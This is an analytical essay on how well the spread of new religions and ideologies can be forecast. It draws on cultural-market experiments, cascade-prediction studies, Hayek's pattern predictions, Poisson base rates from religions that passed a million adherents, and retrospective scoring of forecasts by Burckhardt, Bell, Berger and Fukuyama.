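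A forecaster can be good at predicting individual features of an ideology and still nearly always be wrong about the complete creed. If a forecaster has an 80% chance of answering each of twenty questions correctly, and the answers are independent, the chance of getting all twenty right is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, even though the expected number of correct answers is sixteen. At 95% per question, the expected number rises to nineteen, but the chance of getting all twenty right is still only 36%. Real answers aren't independent, since a movement that abolishes property probably also has views on inheritance, and this raises the chance of getting the whole set right.

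A list of questions may also leave out the one that turns out to matter. MacIntyre illustrates this with a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg, which a moderately good player can win for the Confederates even though their general, Robert E. Lee, lost the real battle. The player is no better a general than Lee but knows from the start which units will fight, on what ground and for how long, while Lee didn't even know that this was going to be the battle. A modern reader of early Christian history has the same advantage over the forecaster of AD 60, because the reader knows which sect to watch. Anyone who spreads probabilities over a list of known doctrines should keep a large share for doctrines that aren't on it.

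Predicting that a doctrine will win is hardest of all, and MacIntyre's other sources of unpredictability matter more here than his example of the wheel. People can't predict decisions they haven't yet made, and an observer who might influence those people can't predict the observer's own decisions either. Rivals also deliberately mislead one another. McDonough describes how Marx, by publishing an account of capitalism's weaknesses, gave capitalists a guide to reforms that could head off the revolution he predicted. Accidents play a part too, as when William III of England died after his horse stumbled on a molehill. An observer in AD 60 couldn't have foreseen Christianity's later privileges, which depended on a decision by Constantine, who wouldn't be born for another two centuries.

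MacIntyre thinks some things can be predicted, and two of his concessions favour class forecasts. He accepts that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely, although nobody can say what the solution will be. He also accepts that people can use statistical regularities without knowing their causes.

### The music market

Nobody can rerun the history of the Roman Empire to find out how often Christianity would become dominant. But Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a small music market that they could run many times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download.

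Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others at random among eight separate "worlds", each of which started with no downloads, and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds had the same songs and the same kind of listeners, so if quality alone decided success, the same songs would have become hits in all of them.

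The researchers measured each song's unpredictability by averaging the differences in its share of all downloads between every pair of worlds. A song with 10% of downloads in one world, 6% in a second and 2% in a third would have differences of 4, 4 and 8 percentage points, which average about 5.3. With eight worlds there are 28 pairs to average.

When people could see the download counts, the songs' shares of downloads differed more between worlds than they did between groups who chose independently, and downloads were more concentrated on a few hits. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs scattered over the screen and then with them ranked by popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore. Ranking the songs made their shares more unequal and less predictable.

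Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent listeners. They found that quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, Watts (2007) gives the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for success, nearly five times the 10% chance of a song picked at random. Someone who knew the songs' quality could therefore make useful forecasts, though they would often be wrong.

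In every world of the experiment where listeners could see download counts, downloads were more concentrated than among the independent listeners, so a forecaster could have predicted that the market would have big hits without being able to name them. The comparison with movements is imperfect because some song has to come first in every world, but there may be no new movement with a million adherents in 2046.

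Ideologies also differ from songs in ways that have opposite effects on how predictable the winner is. A listener could download several songs for free and leave a few minutes later, whereas a convert may give up friends, money and other gods. People probably rely more on others' choices when the stakes are higher and the claims are harder to check, which would make the winner less predictable than a hit song. But movements compete for decades, so small differences in how well they keep their members have time to affect the outcome, which would make the winner more predictable. The experiment can't show which effect is larger, so its 50% figure can't be assumed to hold for religions.

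Later experiments support both sides. In *Leading the Herd astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed 12,207 participants an inverted popularity ranking, so that the most downloaded song appeared to be the least downloaded. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs climbed back. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), Van de Rijt reanalyzed earlier experiments of this kind, ran a new, longer one, and found that the better option eventually ended up ahead in every trial. If this also holds outside the laboratory, chance matters most early on. It is much less clear what "better" means for ideologies, since no group chooses a religion without any influence from others.

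One later experiment used political opinions instead of songs. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) asked 4,581 Americans about issues that the parties hadn't yet taken sides on. In some worlds participants could see which party's supporters had agreed so far. The two parties divided much more sharply in those worlds than where people answered alone, but which party took which side varied from world to world and was nearly random.

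This is the closest thing to a direct test of content forecasting, and it suggests that some of an ideology's positions depend on who happened to speak first. It covers only new and minor issues, so it doesn't show that a party's oldest commitments are equally accidental, or that a religion could just as easily have taught the opposite of its central belief.

### How much of the spread of a post can be predicted

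A failed forecast may mean that the forecaster lacked data, or that the outcome really was open. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to separate these explanations in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*. They imagined a forecaster who knows everything about a post before it starts to spread. If identical posts still end up with different audiences, even this forecaster will make errors. The largest share of the variation that anyone could explain is:

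ceiling = 1 − (average variance among posts that start out identical ÷ variance among all posts)

If posts that start out identical vary 60% as much as posts in general, nobody can explain more than 40% of the variation, however much data they collect.

The researchers then tried to predict how widely links would spread on Twitter, using a very large set of posts and detailed information about users and content. Their best models explained less than half of the variation. Most of the models' predictive power came from how far the same user's earlier posts had spread, and knowing what a post was about added little.

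Those models achieved less than half, which doesn't prove that no model could do better. To explore the limit on prediction, the researchers simulated posts spreading through an artificial network where they knew everything. Predictions could be very good, but only if all posts were equally contagious and the forecaster knew exactly how contagious they were. Even small errors in that knowledge, or small differences between posts, lowered the limit sharply. Real movements differ from one another far more than those posts did, and nobody can measure how contagious they are.

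The founder of a new religion has usually not founded one before, so forecasters lack a track record, the best predictor on Twitter. But a movement grows slowly enough for them to watch it and revise their forecasts. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades Be Predicted?*, waited until people had shared a Facebook photo a few times and then predicted whether the number of shares would double. After five shares their model was right nearly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it improved as they observed more of the spread. The speed of sharing was among the best predictors. Predicting which movement will succeed before anyone has joined is therefore much harder than predicting which of several growing movements will keep growing. Doubling is also a modest target, since a photo with five shares needs only five more, while a sect of 2,000 people has to double about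 nine times to reach a million.

The number of posts that go viral can be predictable even when no one can predict which ones will. If each of a million posts independently has a one in 10,000 chance of going viral, about 100 will, and the number will fall between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time. Large movements are far fewer, so a class forecast about them is less certain than one about millions of posts. If ten candidate movements each have an independent 10% chance of succeeding, the expected number of successes is one, but there is a 35% chance of none.

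### Hayek's pattern predictions

Friedrich Hayek, an economist who was Popper's friend and colleague at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964) that when scientists understand a process but can't collect all the facts, they can still predict patterns. A pattern prediction describes the kind of arrangement that will appear under certain general conditions, but not its particulars. Elsewhere he used the school experiment in which iron filings on a sheet of paper form chains above a magnet. Anyone can predict the chains, but predicting where each filing will lie requires knowing its exact starting position, its weight and how smooth the paper is beneath it.

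Hayek's main example was evolution by natural selection. Organisms reproduce with small variations, and those that leave more offspring become more common. The theory can't predict which species will exist in a million years, but Hayek thought it was testable because it rules some outcomes out. According to the theory, horses won't suddenly give birth to winged foals, and if someone cuts a hind paw off every dog for generations, puppies will still be born with all their paws. He suspected that people underestimate how much the theory rules out because they never think of the animals it excludes.

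Similarly, people keep producing and altering ideologies, and those whose holders recruit and keep more members become more common. This rules out some futures. A movement that forbids all its members to have children and doesn't recruit outsiders won't be large in a century. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, required celibacy and relied on conversion and adoption for new members. When these stopped bringing in enough people, the sect shrank to a handful. But a forecaster who rules out every doctrine of this sort still has an enormous number left.

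Scheall (2015), in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, argues that a data problem and a theory problem determine how specific a prediction in Hayek's sense can be. Hayek stressed the data problem, where scientists have a good theory but can't get the facts they need to apply it. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek gave the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. If we knew the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment, we could probably predict the result, but we will never know all this. The theory problem is that the theory may be incomplete, so that even perfect data would yield only a rough pattern. Since each problem can be more or less severe, predictions range from the exact time of an eclipse to a vague statement about what can't happen.

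Forecasters of ideologies lack both data and theory. Small movements rarely publish reliable membership figures, and most leave few records. No theory yet explains why some religions keep growing quickly while others stall, and more surveys would do little to produce one. On Scheall's account, we should therefore expect forecasters of ideologies to predict less specific patterns than biologists do.

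Hayek's account of pattern prediction does not justify class forecasts such as "some new movement will grow large," even though both leave out the particulars. A class forecast has to say how likely something is by a certain date, while a pattern prediction states only what kind of thing can happen. For example, the rule that successful recruiters become more common is compatible with ten new religions each reaching a million members in the next twenty years, and also with none doing so.

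Drug resistance shows that a forecaster needs observed cases as well as a pattern. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned that people who took too little of it might breed resistant microbes. He couldn't say which microbes or by what chemical means. Natural selection explains why resistance should appear, but Fleming had a stronger reason for his warning because resistant microbes were easy to produce in the laboratory. He knew from the pattern what to look for and from repeated observation that it happened. Hayek's patterns likewise describe what a class forecast is about, but its probability has to come from counting cases.

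In *On the scope and limits of generalizations in the social sciences* (1993), Little argues that there are no social kinds, and he doubts that social cases are alike enough to be counted together. Samples of water behave alike because they share a structure, but two revolutions may have little in common except the name. The same could be true of "new religious movements", a label that covers both a commune of thirty people and a church with missionaries on every continent. If so, the success rate of past movements may be weak evidence of how the next one will do.

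That is a strong reason to choose the reference class carefully, but base rates can still be useful. Insurers can price life insurance even though their customers die of very different causes, because the overall death rate changes slowly and there are millions of deaths to count. Large new movements are rare, so a forecaster has far fewer cases than an insurer and much less evidence that the rate is stable.

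## Estimating the chance that some new movement will spread

A forecaster of new religions can work much as an insurer does, even with only about a dozen past successes to count. The forecaster sets a threshold for success, lists the past cases that passed it, and calculates a rate from the list. The next steps are to estimate how uncertain that rate is with so few cases and to adjust it for ways the coming decades differ from the past. The forecaster has to set the threshold before seeing the list, because anyone who has already seen it can choose a threshold that makes it longer or shorter.

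The list covers movements that began between 1800 and the end of 1999 and reached a million adherents, the same threshold as in the question about 2046. Movements that began later have had little time to grow. As in that question, an offshoot counts if its members name it as their religion. The list leaves out groups that most other Christians accept as fellow churches, such as the Seventh-day Adventists and the Pentecostals, because including them would make it mainly a list of Protestant denominations.

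### Twelve religions that passed a million

Most of the sizes in the table come from the movements themselves. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026) and Jehovah's Witnesses publish their membership every year. The blog post *What is wrong in some societies where new religions are relatively absent?* (2014) reproduces 1990 membership figures for Japan from a book by the scholar Shimazono Susumu. The 2002 magazine article *Oh, Gods!* gives rough totals for several other movements.

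| Movement | Where and when it began | Adherents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latter-day Saints (Mormons) | United States, 1830 | 17.9 million (2025) | The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints |
| Tenrikyo (worships a single creator) | Japan, 1838 | 1 to 2 million | its own claims |
| Baha'i (teaches that all religions are one) | Persia, 1844 or 1863 | over 5 million | its own claims |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | United States, 1870s | 9.2 million (2025) | Jehovah's Witnesses |
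| Ahmadis (a messianic Muslim sect) | India, 1876 or 1889 | perhaps 8 million | *Oh, Gods!* |
| Umbanda (spirit worship and healing) | Brazil, 1920s | perhaps 20 million | *Oh, Gods!* |
| Cao Dai (mixes Asian religions with séances) | Vietnam, 1926 | over 3 million | *Oh, Gods!* |
| Soka Gakkai (lay Buddhism) | Japan, 1930 | 17.7 million (1990) | Shimazono |
| Risshō Kōsei-kai (lay Buddhism) | Japan, 1938 | 6.3 million (1990) | Shimazono |
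| Perfect Liberty Kyōdan (teaches that life is art) | Japan, 1946 | 1.3 million (1990) | Shimazono |
| Bussho Gonenkai Kyōdan (lay Buddhism) | Japan, 1950 | 2.2 million (1990) | Shimazono |
| Falun Gong (meditation and exercises) | China, 1992 | "millions and millions" | *Oh, Gods!* |

Some of these entries might not qualify if checked closely. Umbanda may have fallen short if we count only people who name it as their religion, since only about 400,000 did so in Brazil's 2010 census. Many Brazilians who visit its healers call themselves Catholics.

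The Japanese membership figures are too high as a group. The sociologist Eileen Barker, in *New Religious Movements*, cites an estimate that 10 to 20% of Japan's population follow new religions. But the fifteen movements in Shimazono's table, which lists those with at least 500,000 members, together claim 35.7 million, or 29% of the 1990 population. Unless many Japanese belong to several at once, these movements overstate their size by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 3. If they all exaggerate equally, Perfect Liberty Kyōdan has fewer than a million members even at the low end of that range, and Bussho Gonenkai has fewer than a million at the high end.

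Barker writes that many movements keep no count of their members or distort it, usually upwards, and that the Church of Scientology counts everyone who has ever taken one of its courses. Governments distort the figures too. *Law of the leading digits and the ideological struggle for numbers* (2011) mentions states that favour an official religion or restrict religious censuses.

Even a movement that reports its numbers honestly can have several sizes, depending on who is counted. Jehovah's Witnesses report a peak of 9.2 million members who preached during 2025, but 20.6 million people came to their yearly memorial of Jesus's death. Both numbers are far above the threshold of a million, so it doesn't matter here which one is used, but at a threshold of 10 million the choice would decide whether they make the list.

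### From twelve cases to a probability

Suppose that successful movements begin at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per year. The Poisson formula, which statisticians use for rare events of this kind, gives the chance that at least one begins within *t* years:

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

The chance that no new case begins in t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the average number of cases per year and e is about 2.718. Twelve cases in 200 years make λ = 0.06 per year. Over twenty years, λt is 1.2, so the chance of no new case is e^(−1.2), or about 30%, and the chance of at least one is about 70%.

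Twelve is a small count, and luck could easily have made it eight or seventeen. A forecaster can estimate how far the true rate might differ by finding which rates would make a count of twelve surprising. If the true average were 6.2 per 200 years, a count of twelve or more would occur only one time in forty. If it were 21, a count of twelve or fewer would be equally rare. Putting those two averages into the formula gives chances of 46% and 88%. This range accounts for luck in the count but not for mistakes in the list, and it assumes that the future resembles the past two centuries.

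Even with such a wide range, the forecaster should estimate about 70% rather than default to 50%. That figure comes from averaging the chance over the plausible rates, weighting each rate by how well it fits the count.

According to Hippert and Harvey, in *Factsheet*, some scholars start the history of new religious movements in the 1830s and others at the end of the Second World War. Only three movements on the list began between 1945 and 1999. Three in 55 years gives 66%, almost the same estimate as before, but the range widens to between 20% and 96% because there are fewer cases. A forecaster who uses only recent cases because they are more relevant therefore gets a less certain estimate.

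Secular ideologies need a separate count, since censuses don't record whether people are anarchists. Where an ideology has a party, party membership can substitute for census data. Communism, Italian Fascism and National Socialism each had a party with more than a million members. Three cases in 200 years gives a 26% chance, with a range of 6% to 58%. Treating National Socialism as a kind of fascism leaves two cases and gives 18%. Both figures are probably too low, because many millions of people have supported feminism and environmentalism without joining a party.

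### What a deadline does to the answer

The 70% is the chance that at least one religion founded in the next twenty years will *eventually* pass a million members. Nobody could score that forecast in 2046, because a religion can take much longer than twenty years to grow that large. In Stark's membership table, the Latter-day Saints had 979,454 members in 1945 and 1,111,314 in 1950, so they took at least 115 years from their founding in 1830 to reach a million.

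A forecaster could ask instead whether any movement begun since 1800, new or existing, will pass a million for the first time within the next twenty years. This is much more likely. At least nine of the twelve passed a million in the twentieth century or just after it: the Latter-day Saints, Jehovah's Witnesses and the seven that began in that century. A rate of nine per hundred years gives an 83% chance that at least one will do so in the next twenty. If all twelve passed a million in that period, the chance is 91%.

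The 2046 question is much harder to satisfy because the religion must begin after 2019 and have a million adherents within 27 years. Falun Gong reached a million in ten years at most. The five nineteenth-century movements seem to have taken longer than 27 years. For the other six, the sources above give only upper limits, such as 40 years for Bussho Gonenkai and 44 for Perfect Liberty Kyōdan. So between one and seven movements in 200 years grew fast enough.

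A religion that begins in 2045 has almost no chance of qualifying. If a fast-growing movement typically needs twelve years to qualify, only those that begin in the first fifteen of the 27 years can do so in time. At a rate of one fast-growing movement per 200 years, the chance that at least one qualifies is then 7%. At four per 200 years it is 26%, and at seven it is 41%. Knowing when each movement passed a million would narrow this range more than any refinement of the formula.

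### How many new religions begin, and how small most stay

To forecast whether a named movement will spread, we need an estimate of how many movements fail, which the Poisson calculation does not require. If 1,000 new religions begin in the next twenty years with equal chances of success, and we expect 1.2 of them to succeed, each has a 0.12% chance.

A thousand is probably far too few. NPR's *New Religion in America* (2004) reports that, according to sociologists, about 20 new religions appear each year in the United States. At the same rate per person, the whole world would produce about 440 a year, or 8,800 in twenty years. In *Oh, Gods!*, David Barrett, the editor of the *World Christian Encyclopedia*, counted 9,900 distinct religions and said the number was growing by two or three every day, which comes to between 14,600 and 21,900 in twenty years. At these rates, a particular newcomer's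 chance falls to between one in 7,000 and one in 18,000.

Barrett's two figures are hard to reconcile, because at two or three new religions a day, the world would accumulate 9,900 in nine to fourteen years. If he meant that two or three begin each day, most must disappear soon afterwards, but if he meant the net increase, the daily figure is surely too high.

Counts of existing groups vary just as much. Barker estimates that there are more than 2,000 new religions in the West and probably the lower tens of thousands worldwide, using a definition that includes many New Age groups. The database of a British charity that Barker founded held 5,112 entries in November 2020, of which 2,372 were minority religions and their affiliates. Newcombe and Harvey, in *Inform*, call the database "always incomplete and provisional".

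Nearly all these groups are small. Barker writes that some have twenty members or fewer and others have hundreds or thousands. Very few, she writes, have a credible claim to millions. She also cites Harold Turner's estimate that 10,000 new religions among tribal peoples have at least 12 million adherents in total, an average of about 1,200 per religion.

A new religious movement can stay small and still survive. *Oh, Gods!* states flatly that almost all new religious movements fail, yet according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *New Religious Movements*, a high proportion of those in the United States have survived. Both can be true if "fail" means failing to grow. Stark told the Baptist Standard that most fail because they grow so slowly that their founders lose heart.

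Even taken together, emergent religious groups have involved only a small share of Americans. *Tracking Emergent Religious Groups in the US and Adherence Over Time* (2025) estimates from three national surveys that between 0.2% and 2.2% of Americans have been involved with such groups at some point in the past fifty years, or 0.7 to 7.5 million people in a population of about 340 million. If the low estimate is right, a single new movement with a million American members would be larger than all the present groups combined.

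### How the count goes wrong

People remember the religions that grew. Someone who has heard of 25 new religions, including all twelve on the list, might conclude that a new religion has about an even chance of reaching a million members. The true figure is thousands of times smaller. Specialists can make the same mistake, because research has concentrated on the largest and most controversial groups, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. Kent (2020), in *Spiritual Kinship and New Religions*, mentions a survey of more than sixty movements in Europe and North America that barely covered the Islamic and Chinese ones there. A forecaster can check for this error by drawing names at random from a database such as Inform's. If most of them are unfamiliar, the religions the forecaster remembers are a poor reference class.

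The estimated chance that some new movement will spread is too low if the list omits movements that succeeded, though omitting failed ones does not affect it. A list built from English-language sources is more likely to overlook a large movement in India or Nigeria than one in Utah. It may also overlook a movement that passed a million followers and then collapsed. Adding three more successful movements would raise the estimate from 70% to 78%.

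With young movements, a forecaster can make the opposite mistake and take slow growth for failure. In 1930, a hundred years after their founding, the Latter-day Saints had 670,017 members, and a list of successful movements compiled that year would have left them out. Discover's *Where Have All The Cults Gone?* asks why no new religion founded after 1990 has become a household name, and calls it unlikely that today's groups just need more time to become known. The growth of the Latter-day Saints suggests that time matters a great deal, at least for size.

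Splitting the list by founding date shows the problem. Ten of the twelve movements began between 1800 and 1949, a rate that gives a 74% chance of at least one in twenty years. Two began between 1950 and 1999, which gives 55%. The drop could mean that successful religions have become rarer, or that some founded since 1950 will still reach a million members. Honbushin, a Japanese movement founded in 1961, already claimed 900,000 members in 1990. A fairer comparison would count how many movements from each period reached a million within, say, fifty years of their founding.

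Global data sets can miss such latecomers. *On World Religion Adherence Distribution Evolution* (2008) describes a standard data set that lists about 55 large religions separately and groups some 3,000 others into a single category. A fast-growing movement with 200,000 members could easily go unnoticed in that category.

Successes come in waves, which violates the assumption that they are independent. Six of the twelve movements began between 1920 and 1950, and four of those were Japanese. In Shimazono's longer table, seven of the fifteen began between 1946 and 1954. If we count Japan's four successes as a single event, nine events remain and the estimate falls to 59%.

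Clustering lowers the chance of at least one success even when the average stays the same, because more of the successes fall in periods that already have one. Suppose half of all twenty-year periods fall in a wave and average 2.2 successes, while the other half are quiet and average 0.2. The overall average is still 1.2, but the chance of at least one success is 89% in a wave and 18% in a quiet period, or 54% for a forecaster who doesn't know which is coming.

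To test whether foundings come in waves, we can divide the two centuries into ten blocks of twenty years. The formula predicts that about seven blocks will contain at least one founding. If we date the Baha'i faith from 1863 and the Ahmadis from 1876, five do. If we date the Baha'i faith from 1844, when its forerunner the Báb declared his mission, and the Ahmadis from 1889, when their founder first took pledges of allegiance, seven do. Ten blocks are too few for a firm conclusion, and the result depends on two disputable dates.

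J. Gordon Melton, a historian of American religion, argues in a 2007 paper that new religions appear steadily in good times and bad, in proportion to a country's population, its religious freedom and the share of its people who live in cities. He thinks that apparent waves of new religions are largely an illusion. Relative to population, more began in the United States in the 1950s than in the 1960s or 1970s. But Melton was counting foundings, and the few new religions that become big successes can still come in bursts even if foundings are steady.

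His argument does support one adjustment. The twentieth century should be a better guide than the nineteenth, because the world now has about seven times as many people as in 1830 and far more of them live in cities. Seven of the twelve movements began in the twentieth century, and that rate gives a 75% chance. After the reductions for inflated membership and for waves, the estimate is somewhere between 55% and 75%. The unadjusted 70% is a reasonable starting point, though it is not precise to the nearest percentage point.

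A forecaster can also bias the estimate by choosing the size threshold after seeing the data. In Shimazono's table, four movements have at least a million members, six have at least 900,000 and fifteen have at least 500,000. Someone who wants to show that Japan often produces mass religions might choose 500,000 as the threshold, while a sceptic might choose two million, which only three movements reach. To avoid this, the forecaster can record the threshold and the reason for it beforehand, then repeat the calculation at several others. The conclusion is weak if a small change in the threshold alters it.

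### A hundred million adherents

The chance falls quickly as the threshold rises. The table below includes Falun Gong only in the first row because its size is so uncertain. The third column gives the chance that at least one religion founded in the next twenty years will eventually reach the threshold.

| Adherents | Cases, 1800–1999 | Chance of at least one | Range from the luck of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
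| 1 million | 12 | 70% | 46–88% |
| 5 million | 7 | 50% | 25–76% |
| 10 million | 3 | 26% | 6–58% |
| 100 million | 0 | 0% | 0–31% |

The zero in the last row is a poor forecast. Even if such giant movements began at an average rate of 3.7 every 200 years, about one 200-year period in forty would have none.

A forecaster who has no cases with 100 million adherents can extrapolate from smaller ones. Ausloos and Petroni (2018), in *Statistical Dynamics of Religions and Adherents*, studied survey data on 150 religions in 103 countries. Above about 100,000 adherents, the number of religions with more than *N* adherents was roughly proportional to *N*^(−0.4). Multiplying the threshold by 100 multiplies the number of religions by 100^(−0.4), or about 0.16. Applying this ratio to the twelve cases gives 1.9 religions of 100 million adherents per 200 years, and a 17% chance that one begins in the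 next twenty years.

The extrapolated figure of 17% is probably too high. The surveys include Christianity, Islam and other faiths that have had many centuries to grow, and Ausloos and Petroni examined a second data set that didn't follow the same rule. The rule also predicts about five movements above 10 million, but the list has only three. The extrapolation is still more useful than a count, which gives no usable estimate.

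Excluding Pentecostals matters much more here than it did at the threshold of a million members. Pentecostalism, a form of Christianity that emphasizes healing and speaking in tongues, took shape around 1900, and *Oh, Gods!* cites a projection in the *World Christian Encyclopedia* of more than a billion people by 2050. If it counts as one new movement, there is one case in 200 years and the chance is about 10%, with a range from below 1% to 43%. Barrett put the membership of new independent churches of all kinds at 394 million, about four times the claimed total for the other eleven movements on the list, leaving out Falun Gong. The exclusion therefore removes most of the people in the largest movements.

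Among secular ideologies, communism clearly qualifies, since the Chinese Communist Party alone has about 100 million members. Counting only communism also gives an estimate of 10%.

With a deadline of 2046, all these chances fall almost to zero. A movement with one million members would have to grow by 26% a year to reach 100 million in twenty years. In Stark's table, the Latter-day Saints' fastest five-year growth after 1850 was about 7% a year, from 1960 to 1965. In 2025 they added 477,000 converts and children to a membership of almost 18 million. If they kept adding members at that percentage rate and none died or left, they would reach 100 million around 2090.

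A few very large movements can have more members than all the others on such a list combined. Soka Gakkai alone accounts for half of the 35.7 million members in Shimazono's table. With an exponent as low as Ausloos and Petroni's 0.4, the average size of a religion depends almost entirely on the largest one in the sample, so it is little help in predicting the size of the next one. A forecast of how many people a new faith will affect should therefore give separate probabilities for several size thresholds. A movement with a 70% chance of passing a million members could end up the size of Perfect Liberty Kyōdan or, much less probably, of Pentecostalism.

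## How forecasts about whole classes of movement have fared

The estimates so far come from counting movements that succeeded. Another way to judge forecasts about whole classes of movement is to check whether past forecasts came true.

### Burckhardt's terrible simplifiers

The Swiss historian Jacob Burckhardt wrote to his friend Friedrich von Preen in July 1889 that "terribles simplificateurs" (terrible simplifiers) would one day descend on old Europe. Liberty Fund's *Burckhardt’s Pessimistic Conservatism* says he meant ruthless demagogues who would use mass politics to set up a tyranny, armed with everything that industry, science and technology could supply. Mussolini took power 33 years later and Hitler 44 years later. Hitler was three months old when Burckhardt wrote, so no forecaster could have named him.

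Burckhardt feared in letters of 1870–72 that a "new politics" might demand an absolutist regime (German History in Documents and Images, *Jacob Burckhardt on German Sentiment during and after the War with France*). In January 1880, after an attempt to kill Tsar Alexander II, he wrote that the hunted princes were only the first and that anyone who owned or represented anything should take note, according to Touchstone's *Commonplaces* (2021). He also described the antisemitic agitation of the time as contagious. In a letter of March 1890, he thought men and interests might emerge that would overturn the existing way of life (*Jacob Burckhardt on Bismarck's Legacy (1890)*).

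These letters are better evidence than Gamaliel's speech in Acts. Burckhardt wrote them privately, and the one on antisemitism was first published in 1922, according to German History in Documents and Images. That was eleven years before Hitler took power, so nobody could have invented the letter afterwards to fit him.

The 1889 letter sets no deadline, though, which makes its forecast much easier to fulfil. If a demagogue has a 10% chance of taking over a major European country in any given decade, the chance that it happens at least once is 41% over fifty years and 65% over a century. Burckhardt also had examples to work from. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte had overthrown the French republic in 1851 and won a plebiscite approving the coup, and in January 1889 many Parisians expected General Georges Boulanger, a popular nationalist, to try something similar.

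Other writers gave similar warnings that proved wrong. The English historian Thomas Macaulay told an American correspondent in 1857 that either a Caesar would seize the United States or barbarians from within would lay it waste in the twentieth century. Thomas Carlyle, a Scottish essayist, compared Britain's extension of the vote in 1867 to going over Niagara Falls, and expected all the churches to dissolve within about fifty years. Burckhardt himself thought that modern egalitarianism had doomed the old European culture, according to *Jacob Burckhardt Defender of Culture and Prophet of Doom*. People quote that claim much less often than his forecast of the simplifiers, perhaps because it is harder to say whether it came true.

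Nobody seems to have made a complete list of nineteenth-century warnings about mass politics, so the share that proved right is unknown. If fifty writers made such warnings and five were roughly right, readers today would mostly know the five. Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics before anyone knew the outcomes. He reported in 2005 that, on average, the experts did worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Burckhardt may have had real insight, but one letter remembered because it proved accurate can't show that he did.

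### Three forecasts of quiet

Some forecasters have predicted the opposite, that no powerful ideology or religious revival would arise. Such a forecast is wrong if even one does, so in the earlier example of a hundred long shots it would have only a 37% chance of being right.

The American sociologist Daniel Bell is usually remembered for a forecast of this kind because of the title of his 1960 book, *The End of Ideology*. By ideology he meant a programme for remaking the whole of society that people hold with religious passion, which is narrower than a set of beliefs about how society should be run. Bell argued that Marxism and the other great programmes of the nineteenth century had lost their power over Western intellectuals, who now broadly agreed on a welfare state, a mixed economy and political pluralism. He also wrote that new ideologies of nationalism and economic development were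 rising in Asia and Africa, and that young Western intellectuals were restless and looking for a cause.

If Bell's forecast was that the West would see no more mass enthusiasm for revolutionary ideas, it failed within a decade. Students in Paris and West Berlin marched under portraits of Mao and Che Guevara in 1968, and the Italian Communist Party's share of the vote rose from 23% in 1958 to 34% in 1976. The agreement on the welfare state and the mixed economy lasted until about 1980, when Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan attacked it from the right. Bell was right about Asia and Africa, and his remark about restless young intellectuals fit the 1960s well. But he was mostly describing the 1950s and set no deadlines for his predictions, so it is hard to give the book a single score.

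Peter Berger, a sociologist of religion, made a forecast that is much easier to score. He told the *New York Times* in February 1968 that by the twenty-first century, religious believers were likely to survive only in small sects, huddled together against a worldwide secular culture. In 2020, about three-quarters of the world's people still identified with a religion. Even if half of them did so only in name, about three billion believers would remain. If "likely" meant 80%, Berger's Brier score is 0.64, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have earned.

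Evidence against him had already appeared six years earlier, when Christianity Today's *Ranks Grow Thin* reported that some 120 new sects in Japan had between 12 and 20 million followers, that Islam and Buddhism were sending out missionaries, and that spiritualism was spreading in South America. The article was gloomy about Christianity, but it described a world in which religions were competing with one another rather than all disappearing.

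Berger had a real trend to go on. *Religion in a Revolutionary Society* (Berger, 1974) compared America in the mid-1970s with America in the mid-1950s and found a religious recession, in which church membership was less closely tied to being middle class. In much of Western Europe the decline has continued, and fewer than half the people of England and Wales called themselves Christian in the 2021 census. Berger's mistake was to extend the trend to the whole world. If he had limited the forecast to Western Europe and replaced "small sects" with "a minority of regular worshippers", he would now have a good claim to success.

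Berger later retracted the forecast, and in his essay *Secularism in retreat* he called the idea of a secularized world a mistake. Believing that the modern world was secular, some religious communities had fought it and others had adapted their beliefs to it. He thought both strategies had produced very doubtful results. By 2006 he was arguing that pluralism was a better model than secularization, according to Pew Research Center's *Religion in a Globalizing World* (2006). On this view, modern people live among many faiths and have to choose. Pluralism doesn't imply that religion as a whole will grow, but it gives new movements more opportunities to find converts.

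Francis Fukuyama, then an official at the US State Department, published his essay *The End of History?* in the summer of 1989, a few months before the Berlin Wall fell. He suggested that Western liberal democracy might be the final form of human government. He claimed that no other ideology with universal ambitions would offer a serious alternative, but not that wars or coups would stop or that every country would soon become a democracy. He considered nationalism and religion as possible rivals, and thought political Islam would have little appeal to people who weren't Muslims.

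On this narrow reading, Fukuyama has done fairly well. The Islamic State drew recruits from dozens of countries after 2014, but nearly all were Muslims by birth or conversion. China has become far richer and more powerful without persuading many other countries to adopt rule by a communist party. But many readers took him to predict that democracy would keep spreading, and that prediction has done much worse. Democracy spread quickly in the 1990s, but Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, found that more countries declined than improved in every year from 2006 to 2024.

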